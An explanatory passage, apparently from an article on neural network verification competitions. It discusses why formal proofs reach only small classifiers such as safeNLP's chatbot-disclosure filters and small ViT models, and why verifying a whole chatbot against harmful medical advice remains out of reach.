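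### What can anyone prove about a language model?

The closest the competition comes to language models is safeNLP. Its proposers were motivated by European rules that require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and by the danger of harmful medical advice. The networks they verify are small classifiers that don't produce text. A language model turns each sentence into an embedding of 30 numbers, and a classifier with one hidden layer and about 4,000 parameters uses the embedding to decide whether, for example, the user is asking if they are talking to a robot.

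A proof covers only that classifier, not the chatbot that answers. The proposers suggest using such classifiers as filters for larger systems. This is a sensible use of a small proof, but a filter that detects the question cannot guarantee that the chatbot will answer it honestly.

The networks in the ViT benchmark use the same basic architecture as language models, but they classify images and have at most 76,000 parameters. Even at this size, αβ-CROWN left 77 of 200 local robustness instances unsolved in 2026. NeuralSAT's developers have started working on larger text models, with a 2026 paper subtitled "Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models".

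For a whole chatbot, writing the property and verifying it are both bottlenecks, and solving one would not solve the other. "Never give harmful medical advice" has no formula, because harm depends on the patient and on what the words mean. A second network could judge the answers, as in Xie and colleagues' stop-sign rule, but the proof would then depend on that network's accuracy. A verifier would also have to cover every conversation that could lead to an answer, in a model more than a thousand times the size of VGG-16, and that computation is out of reach.
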